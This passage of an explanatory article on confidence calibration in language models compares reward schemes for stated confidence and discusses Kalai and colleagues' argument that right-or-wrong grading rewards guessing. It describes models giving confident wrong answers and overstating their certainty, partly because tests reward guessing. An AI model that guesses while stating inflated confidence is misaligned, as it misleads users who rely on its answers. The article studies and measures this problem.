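The improvement in ranking is clearer on six other question sets that the researchers didn't use in training. The new model had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model's token probabilities. Its ECE was 0.21, less than half the ordinary model's 0.46 but still large.

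Luo and colleagues reward the ranking directly. They pool the answers in a training batch and sort them by stated confidence. A right answer earns a reward, and a wrong one gets a penalty of the same size. That size is the weight an error at the answer's rank has in the AURC, so it is larger for more confident answers. The reward depends only on the order of the stated numbers, so it doesn't keep them calibrated.

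Yu and colleagues train the model without asking it to state its confidence. The model writes eight answers to each training question. A right answer gets the usual reward plus the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer gets the share that disagree with it. If three of the eight are wrong, each of the three gets 5/7 when they are all the same and 1 when they all differ. This discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer and so appearing confident in it.

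The reward for correctness is still necessary. When the researchers removed it, a Llama model's accuracy fell to about 3%, because wrong answers that all differ earn the maximum reward for agreement.

They trained three small models on HotpotQA, without giving them any paragraphs to read, and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the average ECE, then the average AUROC:

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
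|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.201, 0.743 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.206, 0.748 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.163, 0.702 | 0.199, 0.703 | 0.184, 0.675 |
| Yu and colleagues' reward | 0.108, 0.834 | 0.111, 0.868 | 0.130, 0.805 |

Yu and colleagues' reward improved both calibration and discrimination for all three models. Damani and colleagues' reward improved calibration (lower ECE) but worsened discrimination (lower AUROC) compared with no extra training.

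The comparison between the last two rows isn't entirely fair. For Damani and colleagues' method, Yu and colleagues scored a single answer and its stated confidence. For the other rows, they measured confidence by the agreement among 16 answers and counted a question as right if at least half of the 16 were right. This rule partly builds in a match between confidence and correctness, because if the 16 answers scatter over many meanings, confidence is low and the question almost has to count as wrong. Comparing the first two rows is fairer, since both use this rule.

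The benefit for selective prediction was smaller. Yu and colleagues report the AUGRC, which measures how often a model would give a wrong answer that nobody checks. Compared with rewarding only right answers, their reward lowered the AUGRC from 0.271 to 0.260 for Qwen and from 0.221 to 0.209 for Mistral, but only from 0.212 to 0.210 for Llama. AUGRC also depends on accuracy, and Llama was right more often on HotpotQA when rewarded only for right answers (31% against 27%).

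### Does grading encourage guessing?

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the way developers test language models encourages confident errors. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

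A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests give no points for that. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Developers who want higher scores on these tests therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average. For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, this gives:

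| Penalty k | Expected score of the guess | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 75% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A guess with a 30% chance of being correct is still better than abstaining if the penalty is small, but worse if the penalty is 1. In general, answering is better than abstaining only if p, the probability of being correct, is above k / (1 + k), where k is the penalty. This is the same rule as for deferral, with different penalties.

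Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 30% chance of being right. Without a penalty, the guesser scores about 720 points and the abstainer 600. If each error loses a point, the guesser's 280 or so errors reduce its score to about 440, while the abstainer still has 600.

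A penalty would also reward better error profiles. With k = 3, a classifier that acts on its own confidence answers only when that confidence is above 0.75. On the 1,000 cases in the worked example, C would then score 450 points, compared with 210 for A, 200 for D and E, and 30 for B. Without a penalty, all five would answer every case and score 800.

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the main tests instead of adding new tests for false statements, because a few extra tests won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

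Grading may not be the main cause of overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also attributes overconfidence to training on human ratings, which can favour confident replies whether or not they are right. Results from Damani and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that grading is the main cause. Before they applied any reward, their model was right on 39.7% of the HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was already about 0.93. Rewarding only right answers raised this to about 1, so most of the overconfidence was there before that training.

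A model can also label a guess "30% confident" without losing points on a test that ignores confidence. The argument therefore explains why models answer when they could abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they state such high confidence. A test that scored the stated confidence, for example with the Brier score, wouldn't need to discourage guesses.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a wrong drug dose may kill someone and a wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm. A model trained for one penalty may abstain too often or too rarely under another, unless the test states the penalty with each question and the model adjusts to it.

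*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that models respond to such incentives, but it doesn't test whether new scoring rules on public leaderboards would change what developers build.

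### Frontier models

Most of the results above come from small open models or from early 2025 reasoning models that newer ones have since replaced. Bottman and colleagues included five frontier reasoning models in their 2026 study. They used each model's own written reasoning to break a question into steps, then checked whether answering step by step gave the same answer as answering directly. Adding this check to agreement among repeated answers improved selective prediction in all 16 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero in 12 of them.

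These results measure only discrimination. They suggest that agreement alone misses some errors even in frontier models, but they don't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. The figures for gpt-6-sol in the first section measure neither calibration nor discrimination, because they count its misses and false alarms without relating them to its confidence.

Newer language models may not share the overconfidence of the 2025 ones. Newer image classifiers were underconfident on the same photographs that made older ones overconfident. Anyone who needs to know how a current model's confidence relates to its correctness should measure it on their own questions, which have to be hard enough to produce errors. A model that states 100% for every answer has an ECE of only 0.05 on a test where it is right 95% of the time, but 0.60 on one where it is right 40%.
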